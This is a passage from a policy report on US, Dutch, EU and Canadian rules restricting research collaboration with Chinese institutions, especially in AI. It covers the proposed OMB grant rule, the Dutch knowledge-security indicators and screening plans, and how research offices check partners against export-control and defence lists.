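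Later versions of the amendment allow exceptions if NASA consults the FBI and certifies that an activity meets certain conditions. In 2023, NASA used this exception to let scientists it funds apply to study Moon rocks that China had brought back. The exception can therefore work, but most of the people involved found it worth the effort only because the samples were rare and scientifically valuable.

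### What OMB has proposed

OMB has proposed a similar restriction for every agency that makes grants. Section 200.220 of the proposal would forbid recipients to spend federal funds to support any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign country or entity. This is broader than the Wolf Amendment because it includes multilateral work. For example, a benchmark project involving 30 universities could fall under the ban if one of them is in China.

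Summaries of the proposal have differed on which countries it covers because OMB's definition names none. A covered foreign country is one that a statute, an executive order or other federal law designates as a foreign adversary, as a "country of particular concern", or as subject to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defence or intelligence. Federal lists of adversaries vary, though all include China. Some statutes list China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, while a Commerce Department regulation also includes Cuba. The sanctions and restrictions category has no obvious boundary because the United States restricts defence trade with many countries, so a university would need OMB or the funding agency to tell it which countries that category covers.

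Covered entities fall into three groups. The first is any entity that a covered country owns or controls, or that acts on its behalf. Since the Chinese state runs the country's public universities, this would include nearly all of an American AI researcher's likely academic partners in China, even those that do no military work. The second is organisations that federal agencies have put on certain statutory lists as entities of particular concern. The third is any organisation affiliated with a covered country's military, intelligence or security services. A private Chinese start-up might fall outside all three groups, so an American laboratory could find it easier to work with a private company than with a public university.

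Neither the topic of the research nor the publication of its results makes a difference under the section, and OMB has included no exemption for fundamental research. A project that needs no export licence because every result will be public could still be ineligible for federal money.

The ban would apply to research costs, technical assistance, travel and other direct spending, and to indirect costs allocable to the collaboration. Indirect costs are a grant's contribution to shared expenses such as buildings, electricity and administration. OMB says it wants to stop people from using cost allocation to get around the restriction. It adds that recipients may still use non-federal funds for foreign collaborations. A professor could pay for a joint project with Tsinghua out of a private gift, but she would have to keep the project separate from her NSF grant. That is simple for plane tickets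 but harder for a computing cluster that both projects use, or for a research assistant who has a useful idea about one project while being paid for the other.

It is less clear how the ban would apply to individuals. Employing a Chinese citizen in Pittsburgh does not appear to be collaboration with a covered entity, since she is neither a country nor an organisation. But if she holds a Chinese government scholarship under an agreement between that government and the university, the agreement might count as collaboration.

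An agency could make an exception where a federal statute expressly authorised the activity. Otherwise, the agency head or a designee would have to find both that the activity "does not pose a risk to national security" and that it is in the national interest. Read literally, the first test would be very hard to meet, because an official can rarely show that an exchange of technical knowledge carries no risk, and OMB does not ask officials to weigh a small risk against a large benefit. In practice, the difficulty of getting an exception would depend largely on whether agencies set up a routine process or left each professor to petition the head of an agency such as NSF.

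Section 200.202(e) covers foreign partners from any country. Research awards would have to go to organisations formed under US law, unless a statute expressly authorised a foreign recipient or a senior political appointee found a compelling interest. Under a "domestic-first framework", agencies could include an international element only if they found it justified, consistent with the programme and in the national interest. Among other things, they would consider whether the science needs it and whether it gives access to expertise, data or facilities that are not reasonably available in the United States. Foreign organisations could still take part as subrecipients or contractors of an American university. A group in Toronto might join this way, but a Chinese state university would still face the restrictions in section 200.220.

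The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) describes a further review in which senior appointees would check proposals against agency priorities and the national interest. The rule would also let agencies end an award, to the extent the law permits, whenever they decided that doing so was in their interest. A collaboration with China that one administration had approved could lose its funding under the next.

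### Where the proposal stands

Comments closed on 13 July, and OMB meant to finish the rule by 1 October. *The Year-End Pile-Up*, a commentary from Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, reports about 496,769 comments. The proposal also covers peer review, diversity programmes and the cancellation of grants, so we can't tell from this total how many people wrote about China.

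On 2 September, President Trump then signed a stopgap spending law. Section 157 prohibits OMB from finalising the rule, or any substantially similar one, on or before 11 December. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Members were also voting to keep the government open, so the margins are weak evidence of support for the block itself.

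The OMB rule was still a proposal on 7 December, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) reported objections to it. Senator Collins and some House Democrats favour extending the block on publishing a final rule, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule once it has dealt with the comments, though the rule generally can't take effect for at least 30 days after that.

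The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) reports in its appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that several agencies are already writing parts of the proposed rule into their own policies. NSF instead removed from its draft guidance the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal. AIBS does not identify the parts that the other agencies are adopting, so they may or may not include the ban on collaboration.

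The proposal may also exceed OMB's legal authority. OMB makes no grants itself and now issues guidance that agencies must put into effect. Under the proposal, its future changes would bind universities without a new rule from each agency. OMB relies mainly on a 1990 law that lets it lead the executive branch on financial management. The Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) notes that this law does not expressly let OMB impose requirements on anyone outside the executive branch, and that no federal court appears to have ruled on the question. Opponents have threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). They would have a serious argument that OMB cannot bind universities directly, but winning might not protect a collaboration with China, because agencies have their own authority to set grant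 conditions.

### The SAFE Research Act

Some members of Congress wanted to go further than OMB. The SAFE Research Act, proposed by John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had collaborated in the previous five years with institutions controlled by a foreign adversary. Collaboration included co-authoring papers and supervising students. The House included the act in its version of the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text in December 2025.

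Under OMB's proposed rule, a professor could use private money to write a paper with researchers at Peking University and keep her NSF grant. Under the SAFE Research Act, she could have lost the grant over the same paper, even if she had written it before the act existed. Because Chinese co-authors are so common in AI, the act would have disqualified many established researchers in the field, or at least left them having to defend work they did in 2021.

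The next defence bill is now before Congress, and Senate leaders may combine it with the new stopgap spending measure. The House used last year's defence bill to advance the SAFE Research Act, and Congress used a stopgap to restrain OMB. Supporters and opponents of a ban may therefore bargain over a single package.

### Openness and its critics

OMB defends section 200.220 chiefly on grounds of consistency. It reasons that Congress has already decided that collaboration with China is a risk at NASA, and that a single standard would reduce the risk elsewhere. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Congress has renewed the Wolf Amendment year after year without extending it to NSF or the National Institutes of Health, which could equally mean that it sees space as a special case. In explaining the section, OMB gives no example of a grant through which a Chinese partner obtained something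 harmful.

Supporters of tighter rules have better arguments. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, reviewed the 1985 directive in 2024 and described what had changed since. Civilian technology now matters more to armed forces, academic research is closer to commercial products, and China, which has a policy of military-civil fusion, is a stronger competitor in most civilian fields than the Soviet Union was. Some critics add that the exchange is lopsided because Chinese partners do not consistently share their data and results. All of this applies to AI. JASON nevertheless concluded that the directive's principles remained valid.

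Scientists reply that a ban would cut Americans off from work that will go ahead without them. Song (2026), in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, reports that a physicist who helped discover the Higgs boson believes the rule would have stifled that breakthrough. Particle physics depends on very large international teams, so a ban on multilateral work is hardest to defend in that field. AI research can usually do without a particular partner, so the Higgs example somewhat overstates what it would lose. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) quotes critics who foresee a "near-complete decoupling" of the two scientific communities. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an obvious interest in the outcome, but American academics have made the same complaint.

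Universities also worry about losing foreign researchers, some of whom may choose another country if their contacts at home become a liability. The Congressional Research Service cites figures showing that more than 20 percent of the American science and engineering workforce was born abroad. AIBS complains that OMB could not quantify the costs of the proposal, which OMB concedes. The missing estimate is a defect in a rule of this size, but it means that neither side knows how large the costs would be.

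Federal policy also requires agencies to make the publications and supporting data from the research they fund available to everyone without delay, so engineers at a Chinese army institute could still read them under OMB's rule. The rule could, however, reduce how much collaborators share early results and know-how. Both are useful to a competitor, particularly in a field where much of the skill lies in getting large models to train properly. But Chinese groups now have plenty of know-how, and Americans can learn from them too. If the Americans in a joint project are learning as much as they teach, ending it may leave the United States no safer.

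### Human rights in the American rules

Very little in these rules concerns what a Chinese partner does to people in China. The disclosure forms cover posts and money. A talent programme counts as malign because of wrongs to the American employer or funder, such as theft and concealment. Security programmes protect the university's own data, staff and travellers. A professor could truthfully disclose a grant from a company that builds face recognition for the police in Xinjiang without having to answer any question on the form about that police work.

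The clearest exception is in the Wolf Amendment. Before NASA can approve bilateral work with China, it must certify that the activity will not involve knowing interactions with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The test covers named officials, not institutions, and applies to few AI researchers.

OMB's proposal might introduce a human-rights check by accident. It uses the term "country of particular concern", which the International Religious Freedom Act of 1998 applies to governments responsible for severe violations of religious freedom. The State Department has long designated China as one, but OMB does not say whether it means the term in that sense. If it does, the ban would also cover countries not generally regarded as adversaries, such as Saudi Arabia. The clause on organisations affiliated with "security services" could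 cover a company that works closely with the Chinese police, but OMB does not define "affiliated" and gives national security as its reason.

Otherwise, human rights enter the rules through export control. The Defense Department's reviewers consult the Entity List, so they see the Xinjiang listings of 2019. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has also considered human rights in most export licence decisions. But this review happens only when someone applies for a licence, and a researcher who publishes all her results usually has no reason to apply.

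## How do the Dutch knowledge-security rules work, and how do they fit EU policy?

A Dutch university may work with a Chinese AI laboratory if sanctions and export law allow it and the university's executive board accepts the remaining risks. The government advises on those risks, and since 2022 its advice has covered whether the research could help a state repress people, a question British and American officials mostly leave out. Ministers also wanted compulsory background checks on people who work with sensitive technology, but in June 2026 they dropped the broad version of that plan. The EU's 2024 Recommendation is similar advice, but the EU has also limited Chinese participation in some of the research it funds.

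### The guidelines and the question of repression

The Dutch central government, universities and research institutes jointly issued the *National knowledge security guidelines* in January 2022. The guidelines use "knowledge security" to cover the unwanted transfer of knowledge, covert influence on research and teaching, and ethical questions about partners in states that do not respect fundamental rights. One ethical concern is the risk that such a state will use research results for repression, and the guidelines advise institutions to consult an ethics committee about it. The Dutch enterprise agency (RVO), on its *National Contact Point for Knowledge Security* page, describes the same risk as helping to develop technology that these countries "can use to oppress their citizens".

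In 2025 the government and the institutions reworded the definition. Its ethical part now covers violations of ethics or integrity in which state actors use knowledge and technology to violate or undermine Dutch and European values and applicable treaties. The new wording is in *Indicatoren voor Risico-inschatting Internationale Samenwerkingen Kennisveiligheid* (2025), a set of risk indicators appended to the guidelines.

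Under the 2022 version, the partner's country was enough to raise the ethical question, even for a project on crop yields with a university in a repressive state. Under the 2025 version, the question depends on what a state does with the knowledge, so the crop project would probably pass, while a face-recognition project would still need a closer look. But the new definition mentions neither human rights nor fundamental rights, and it covers misuse by states only. It therefore applies more clearly to a camera company that sells to the police than to one that sells to private employers. The reference to "applicable treaties" may bring some rights back in, since China has ratified the UN convention against racial discrimination, but a research office would need a lawyer to determine which treaties count. One of the indicators is plainer than the definition and covers human rights explicitly.

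The full revision came in summer 2026. In a letter to parliament of 11 June, the education ministry (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026) announced that it would be published in early July, with a threat assessment that the intelligence services had helped to update. By mid-August Ad Valvas, the independent newspaper of VU Amsterdam, was reporting on the new text in *Guideline* (2026). The article mentions no change to the third part of the definition, but it is about academic freedom and might not have covered one.

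The drafters admit that security measures can harm the openness and academic freedom they are supposed to protect, an admission Ad Valvas describes as new. They want institutions to weigh security, openness and academic freedom consciously, and they accept that freedom must sometimes give way. They also call for a "country-neutral and non-discriminatory" approach and warn staff against treating every student from China or Iran as an extension of the regime at home. They concede that staff and students don't always find it easy to distinguish a student from the regime.

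### What the indicators ask

The indicators are not binding. Central government and the institutions compiled them as a common minimum, using checks that Dutch institutions already had in place. They apply to new collaborations with organisations where there is an agreement or an investment of money, staff or equipment. They also cover scholarship programmes and guest researchers. Two professors who write a paper together without a contract or budget are probably not covered, even if the subject is sensitive.

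Suppose a computer-vision group in Eindhoven wants to work with a university in Wuhan on software that follows pedestrians from one camera to the next. A Chinese government scholarship would pay for two visiting doctoral students.

The university first has to check whether the project is legal. This depends on whether the partner is on an EU or UN sanctions list, whether sanctions cover the research field, and whether the EU's dual-use regulation requires an export licence. As in Britain, emailing a file or sharing it through a cloud service can count as an export. If sanctions forbid the transfer, the university can't go ahead, however valuable the research is.

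The university then looks at the partner's country and institution. It checks whether the country runs an offensive programme, such as a cyber programme, against Dutch and Western interests, and whether the partner has, or used to have, links to an organisation outside the EU that has military ties and poses a threat. The university should check at least the past five years, and sometimes ten. Other warning signs are state control, secrecy clauses in a contract, a partner with no verifiable track record, and past military use of research that was meant to be peaceful. The university should also consider whether a partner in a friendly country could be a route to a less friendly one.

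At this stage the policy is not fully country-neutral, because institutions must look specifically at the countries that the Dutch intelligence services name in their threat assessments (China, Iran, North Korea and Russia). The Wuhan university's location therefore counts against it from the start, while a location in Seoul would not. Yet institutions may not rule out a whole country in advance, because only the government gives directions of that kind, so they must assess each Chinese partner individually.

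The university next asks about the topic: whether the project involves sensitive technology that isn't already public, whether it has broad uses in vital infrastructure, and whether its purpose is to develop, study or produce applications for the armed forces, police, intelligence or security services. AI is one of four examples of sensitive knowledge, along with quantum research, biotechnology and missile technology. Fundamental research can be less risky, but less so if someone already has a dangerous application in mind or an outside funder is involved.

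The mention of the police is useful because it brings surveillance into the security part of the check. But the question is about purpose, so if the Eindhoven group is studying road safety, it can truthfully answer no, even though the police could use the same software to follow a dissident through a city.

The questions on funding cover where the money comes from, why the partner is offering it, whether one outside party pays for most of the work, and whether a threatening state is behind the funding. For scholarships, the university asks whether the students will stay for less than two years with a topic and supervision from home, whether they will work on sensitive technology that isn't public, and whether they come from a military-linked university in a threatening country. The two students from Wuhan might raise all three concerns without having done anything wrong.

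Finally, the university considers ethics. It asks whether the researchers' own freedom could come under pressure, whether a country involved severely restricts academic freedom, and whether anyone could use the results or data in ways that conflict with respect for human rights. This last question covers possible uses, so it applies to the pedestrian software even though the question about purpose does not. The drafters suggest searching reliable media for reports of abuses and repeating the search during the project to find unethical applications. They also warn that data on marginalised groups could reach a repressive government, which could retaliate against research participants.

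The indicators do not cover individual people, except where sanctions or other laws apply. A university can therefore work through the whole list without assessing either student as a person.

### How the answers add up

The assessment has no score or pass mark. Unless the project is illegal, one risk does not make it unacceptable, but several together can indicate that it is undesirable. The university should weigh the risks against the opportunities and consider its own safeguards, such as rules on who can enter a laboratory or open a file. It can also change the project. For example, the Eindhoven group might use only synthetic video, keep its code on a server in the Netherlands and decline the scholarship.

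These changes would reduce some risks more than others. A locked server may stop a visitor from copying unfinished code, but it doesn't stop a police contractor from using the method once the paper is published. The Dutch rules do at least include a written question about human rights that every university should ask, but they don't set out how to weigh a human-rights risk against a scientific benefit. Institutions use their own ethical criteria, so decisions can differ between universities, as they do in Britain.

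### The Contact Point and the final decision

A university that is unsure can ask the Contact Point for Knowledge Security, where several ministries and the intelligence services pool their expertise and give a single answer. It is the closest Dutch equivalent of Britain's Research Collaboration Advice Team. The ministry counted just over 640 pieces of advice in four years, somewhat more than the number of cases the British team handled over a similar period, although the two may count differently. *Weerbare wetenschap*, an evaluation for the ministry (de Boer, de Moor and colleagues, 2026), describes the advice as non-binding and leaves the main responsibility with the institutions.

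The Contact Point takes questions about any country, but it does not advise on whether to appoint a particular researcher or admit a particular student. According to RVO, it cannot accept documents with personal data, such as a CV. The Eindhoven group could ask it about the university in Wuhan but not about the two students.

The minister plans to add a centre of expertise on sanctions, export law and sensitive technology, and to let the Contact Point warn institutions before they ask. She also hoped to send parliament a bill by the end of 2026 to give the Contact Point's advisory work a temporary legal basis. Its advice would still not be binding under these plans.

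The university's executive board decides. A letter of 13 June 2025 from the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2025) sets out what the government can do if it still sees a danger to national security. The minister first explains the government's concerns to the board and asks how it plans to reduce the risk. If the board persists and the minister suspects espionage, he or she informs the public prosecutor. If the minister suspects a breach of sanctions, he or she can inform the authority that enforces them. In other cases, the minister raises the matter with the university's supervisory board, which employs the executive board.

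So the minister has no general veto over a lawful collaboration. If the minister warns a supervisory board about a threat to national security, the board will probably take the warning seriously, but it can still back the university. The procedure also covers only national security. Under the letter, the minister has no comparable route if the only objection to a project is that it might help police in Xinjiang.

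Advice can still have large effects. The ministry cites reporting by the broadcaster NOS that hundreds of collaborations and job applications did not go ahead because universities' own knowledge-security teams advised against them.

A reported plan at Leiden University is a current test of how far a university board can go. Cursor's *fraud complicates screening at universities* (2026), an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news outlet, repeats a report in the newspaper NRC that Leiden is planning an exchange programme with Xi'an Jiaotong University. The first 200 Chinese students could arrive as early as 2029. Xi'an Jiaotong reportedly has close ties to the army, which is a serious warning sign under the indicators but does not rule out cooperation. The assessment would depend a good deal on what the students study, because a law student has less access to sensitive technology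 than someone in a quantum laboratory.

### The checks on people that already exist

The government already screens some people under sanctions law. Since 2019 a task force has examined students and staff in certain sensitive fields to prevent universities from giving forbidden technical help to sanctioned countries. In 2025 the scheme covered Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the ministry has since added Belarus to its description. The university must request a check on everyone who joins a covered department. If the task force refuses an exemption, the university may not give that person access, but for Iran the task force only gives advice.

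From 2019 to 2024, universities made 2,019 requests. Two ended without an exemption, because of a refusal or for another reason, and 13 led to a warning of heightened risk under the Iran rules. Together these were less than 1 percent of requests. The average wait fell from 5.2 weeks in 2020 to 2.8 weeks in 2024. The figures show that a small scheme can be fairly quick, but not how many dangerous applicants it deterred or how many got through.

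China is not one of the scheme's target countries. Chinese students in covered departments still have to go through the check, but the task force looks for the risk that technology will reach Iran or North Korea and is not set up to find ties to the Chinese army. Machine-learning groups outside the covered fields don't need the check. The indicators and the Contact Point don't cover individuals either, so the university's personnel department has to assess most Chinese AI researchers on its own.

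### The screening bill

The screening bill was supposed to fill this gap. Robbert Dijkgraaf, then education minister, announced the plan in 2022, and his successor Eppo Bruins opened a public consultation on a draft in April 2025. Anyone seeking access to a high-risk unit in a sensitive field would have needed the minister's approval, and the minister's decision would have bound the university. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, the government confirmed that support staff with access to sensitive technology would also need screening. Pascoe (2026), in *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped*, reports that 8,000 students and researchers a year were expected to need screening. That is more than twenty times the roughly 340 requests a year that the sanctions task force has handled.

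The draft came with a list of sensitive technologies. AI counts as sensitive under the indicators, which refer universities to that list for the details. The numbers would have depended heavily on how much of AI the list covered. A researcher who trains models for military drones is easy to classify, but biologists and economists now use AI too, and few of them have anything of military use.

When Bruins opened the consultation, he wrote in his letter of 7 April that screening was more relevant than ever (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2025). His main argument was the insider threat, the risk that a researcher, employee or student passes on sensitive knowledge the university has given them access to. A contract with a partner institution offers little protection against this.

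It is also doubtful that universities can find such people themselves. In a study for the ministry, the research institute RAND Europe found that applicants can easily leave a military project or a particular university off their CVs. Cursor reports that some also forge diplomas, and that such fraud is hard to detect when a foreign government helps. Another study found that Dutch institutions check identity documents at several points but are less thorough with CVs and references. RAND Europe recommends screening people more than once, sharing more information between institutions and government, and cooperating with the rest of Europe.

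The universities agreed that the threat was real but opposed the bill. Their response, *Zware lasten, schijn van veiligheid* ("heavy burdens, appearance of security"; Nederlandse universiteiten, 2025), deals with workability, waiting times and cost. They would have had to separate sensitive work from everything else, physically and digitally, before they could determine who needed a check. That is hard in an AI department, where people share servers, code and offices. Another response, *Consultatie Wetsvoorstel Screening Kennisveiligheid* (2025), objected to disproportionate risks for the research sector and stressed the need for a level playing field in Europe. A good candidate may choose Munich over Delft if Delft requires a three-month check and Munich requires none.

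### Why the minister dropped the broad version

On 11 June 2026 the new minister, Rianne Letschert, told parliament that broad screening was "not feasible". The central government's letter *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) explains that she had judged the bill on effectiveness, workability and proportionality, and that it met none of these criteria.

The first problem was that the ministry had not found a good way to define exactly where screening was necessary, so universities might have requested far more checks than the country needed. Long queues would have put off the people the Netherlands wanted to attract. Screening also achieves little if the state checks only the university's staff on a sensitive project shared with a company, or if the same knowledge can leave through a partner in a neighbouring country.

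Another problem was that the draft left each university to decide which of its units required screening, and the ministry's lawyers concluded that those decisions would have to be published. A foreign intelligence service could have used them to identify the laboratories most worth targeting. Letschert now wants central government to choose the units, but this requires people who understand the latest science, national security and geopolitics, and she admits that they are scarce and spread across many organisations. The task would be especially hard in AI, where an official's knowledge of what is sensitive can be out of date within a year.

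Other public bodies had doubts too. The education inspectorate, which was to supervise the scheme, was unsure whether it could, partly because it did not know what the bill meant by "access". The government's advisers on regulatory burden wanted better evidence that the scheme was necessary and that universities could operate it. The costs also looked likely to be well above the earlier estimate. The data protection authority was more positive, and its advice made the minister confident that the bill struck a good balance on privacy.

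The coalition agreement proposed screening only researchers and doctoral students from outside the EU. Letschert told parliament that this would be legally untenable, and that the law would have to cover Dutch and other EU citizens as well. Country-neutrality is therefore a legal constraint as well as a principle. Screening all nationalities makes the scheme fairer and can catch a Dutch researcher whom a foreign state has recruited, but it also adds many checks on people who are very unlikely to be a risk.

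Letschert confirmed on 30 October, in Rijksoverheid's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), that she is now studying a narrow version of the screening. *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026), in Radboud University's independent magazine Vox, reports that she wants a shorter list of technologies and may leave out students altogether. She can't yet say which fields will remain, so AI groups don't know whether they will be on the list. She is also considering requiring institutions to run their own access policies instead of having the state screen people. She hopes to tell parliament in spring 2027 whether narrow screening is feasible. The government would then still have to redraft the bill and get it through both houses, so compulsory screening before 2028 looks unlikely.

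The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) and the research funder NWO, which both run research institutes, welcomed the narrower plan. They still fear for academic freedom and warn that screening could lead to unintended discrimination. Even if a scheme formally applies to every nationality, officials can still refuse mostly Chinese and Iranian applicants because they will be looking for ties to those states. The universities' association would rather keep the responsibility with universities and wants clearer guidance on research with both civilian and military uses.

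Leaving out students would make the scheme much cheaper, and a master's student usually sees less unpublished work than a postdoctoral researcher. The law might then not apply to the 200 students Leiden expects from Xi'an.

In the meantime, the government is giving universities €80 million up to 2031 for digital and physical security, on top of €17.6 million in late 2025. The minister also plans to sort institutions by risk profile, so that an arts college does not carry the same burden as a technical university.

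### The European Recommendation

The 2025 Dutch definition has the same three parts as the definition in the Council of the EU's Recommendation of May 2024. They differ mainly in the third part, where the Council explicitly mentions fundamental rights, while the Dutch definition mentions values and treaties and specifies that the user is a state. The European wording is therefore now somewhat stronger on human rights, although the idea appeared first in the Dutch guidelines, and the Dutch indicators turn it into a question that a research office can answer.

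Dutch policy also influences EU policy. The European Commission's monitoring report on research security, published in February 2026, presents several Dutch measures as good practice. The Dutch government supports a European centre of expertise and a shared platform for checking partners, because one university's refusal achieves little if the same Chinese laboratory then finds a partner in another member state.

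Unlike the Recommendation, the conditions on EU research funding are binding. Horizon Europe is the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. Its founding regulation lets the Commission limit who may take part in work that affects the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. In the 2023–24 work programme, the Commission excluded organisations based in China from "innovation actions", which fund close-to-market work such as prototypes and large demonstrations. The exclusion also covered subcontractors and unpaid partners. Chinese universities could still join many ordinary research projects but usually had to bring their own funding.

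Unlike the Dutch indicators, the EU's exclusion from innovation actions depended on where a university was based, so a Chinese university with no military ties and an excellent ethics record still could not join one. The same university might well have been welcome in a basic research project on why neural networks fail. EU policy is therefore country-neutral in its general advice but not in all of its funding rules.

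The EU could adopt binding rules next. The Dutch minister supports including knowledge-security measures in EU directives and regulations, and names the European Research Area Act and the research programme that will follow Horizon Europe in 2028. Depending on its wording, a provision in the Act could apply to a Dutch university that pays for its work with Wuhan entirely from its own budget, which the new programme's funding conditions would not cover.

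## How is a Chinese partner screened for links to the military or to surveillance?

In Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, a university's own research office does most of the checking. Its staff work out exactly which organisation the partner is and who controls it, look for it on government lists, and read what Chinese sources report about its laboratories and customers. They also check the people involved before deciding whether the project can go ahead. Searching the lists takes minutes. Reading the Chinese sources can take days, but many links to the police appear only there, if they appear anywhere.

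### Finding the right name

A search for the partner's English name can easily fail, because even governments misspell the names of Chinese institutions. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, lists foreign research institutions that it considers a threat to the research it funds. The July 2026 edition, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, spells Xi'an Jiaotong University (Leiden's prospective exchange partner) as "Xi'an Jiatong University" and Hangzhou Dianzi University as "Hangzhao Dianzi University". A search for the correct spellings would find neither. A compliance officer should search for the Chinese characters too, though these can also be wrong. For example, the Chinese printed beside the Air Force Command College means "institution code".

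Some names are also easy to confuse, such as the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu. Chinese organisations have an 18-character registration number, the unified social credit code, that identifies which one signed the contract.

The officer then checks who owns or runs the partner. The Chinese business register lists a company's shareholders and directors. For a university, she needs to know which part of the state runs it, since some universities belong to a ministry with defence responsibilities.

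A defence company can be hard to recognise under the name of one of its research units. CEIAS's *United Kingdom* (2025), a study by an Asian-studies institute in Bratislava, found eight collaborations between British universities and China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, which makes missiles and rockets. Five were first identified under other names, such as the State Key Laboratory of Space-Ground Integrated Information Technology, which a busy officer could mistake for an ordinary academic laboratory.

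### Lists that restrict exports and dealings

An entry on the US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports but does not by itself ban co-authorship. Commerce added the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) to the list in May 2024. George Mason University's *Additional Restrictions Placed on Universities in China* tells research staff that sending USTC anything covered by the export regulations now requires a licence, even ordinary commercial technology that could otherwise go to China without one. Officials review applications with a presumption of refusal. The restriction applies to covered items wherever they are, so a British university would also need a US licence to send USTC a US-made processor.

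*US Restricts Exports to Top Quantum Labs in China* (Taylor, 2024) reports that the exemption for fundamental research generally still applies, so a professor in Ohio can publish a theorem with a USTC colleague but can't send him a prototype without a licence. The same distinction applies to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Commerce added to the Entity List in March 2025. George Mason still asks staff to contact its research integrity office about any dealings with listed institutions, in case someone transfers technology by mistake.

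The Entity List currently covers only the organisations named on it. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that in September 2025 Commerce issued a rule extending the list to foreign companies that listed parties own by 50 percent or more, alone or together. Commerce suspended this "affiliates rule" that November as part of a trade deal with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule comes back, an officer will need ownership records for every company partner. The rule would cover a listed firm's wholly owned subsidiary but not a start-up in which a listed university holds a tenth of the shares.

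The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) is the strictest. US persons generally may not deal with anyone on it, even if no exports are involved. The ban also covers companies at least half owned by listed parties, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. Even unpaid research might count as a service to a listed partner, so an American university would need legal advice before starting a joint paper. The Treasury listed the Xinjiang public security bureau in 2020 over human rights abuses, but the list seldom decides a case about a Chinese university.

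The Treasury also keeps a list of Chinese military-industrial companies. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) describes a general prohibition on US persons buying or selling the listed companies' publicly traded securities. This investment ban affects a university's endowment managers more than its laboratories.

### The Pentagon's two lists

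The Defense Department's 1260H list names "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published in June, includes Alibaba and Baidu, two large AI developers. A listing mainly affects what the Pentagon buys. It imposes no sanctions and doesn't prohibit trade, as Morrison Foerster explain. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not buy directly from these companies or from others they control. From 30 June 2027 it also may not buy products that contain theirs, according to Inside Government Contracts' *What the Updated 1260H List Means for Biotechnology Procurement* (2026). A computer scientist can still write a paper with Alibaba's engineers, but if her university sells the Pentagon software after that date, it may have to check whether the software contains an Alibaba model.

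The Section 1286 list, named after a section of the 2019 defence act, matters more to academics. It names universities and institutes. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the July 2026 edition contains 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. The list misspells Xi'an Jiaotong. From the 2026 financial year, the Defense Department may not fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution or uses its equipment. This ban applies even if a project publishes everything, which usually takes it outside export control.

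The ban applies to Pentagon money, so it doesn't stop a professor from writing a paper with Fudan University on a National Science Foundation grant. But the department warns that working with an individual affiliated with a listed institution may harm a researcher's eligibility for federal funding. Congress extended the ban in the 2026 defence act. AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary from an association of American research universities, describes the extended ban as restricting funding where an individual receives support from a listed institution. A visiting student on a Fudan stipend could therefore affect the funding of a laboratory that has no agreement with Fudan.

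A listing also removes the protection that the law on malign talent programmes gives to open scientific contact. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University were added to the list in July, so this protection no longer covers workshops that either university runs.

### Canada's policy

Canada combines a list of organisations with a list of technologies. Its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern took effect in May 2024 and applies to federal research grants. If a project aims to advance a technology on the government's sensitive list, which includes AI, nobody whose work the grant supports may be affiliated with a "named research organisation" or receive money or in-kind help from one. The researchers must attest that they meet these conditions. The government has named about 100 organisations, most of them in China and the rest in Russia and Iran.

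The policy would stop a Canadian biologist from using a federal grant to build a better vision model with a named university. She could still work with that university if she only used existing software to count birds, because that does not advance AI. This test is more precise than a list of names alone, but someone has to decide when using AI becomes research on AI. The policy covers only federal grants, so it does not ban joint papers in general.

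### Looking for military work

Even if a partner is not on any of the lists, an officer still has to check whether it does defence work. The universities with the clearest defence ties are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. They belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the state agency for the defence industry, and they train many of that industry's engineers. All seven are on the Section 1286 list.

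Defence laboratories inside civilian universities are less obvious. The Pentagon lists one at Huazhong University of Science and Technology that works on processing images from several parts of the spectrum, which is close to ordinary computer vision. It lists another at North University of China under eight other names, two of which include the name of a company or institute belonging to CETC, the military contractor that worked with the University of Technology Sydney. A laboratory at Xidian University also appears as the "Science and Technology on Antenna and Microwave Laboratory", a name that doesn't mention defence.

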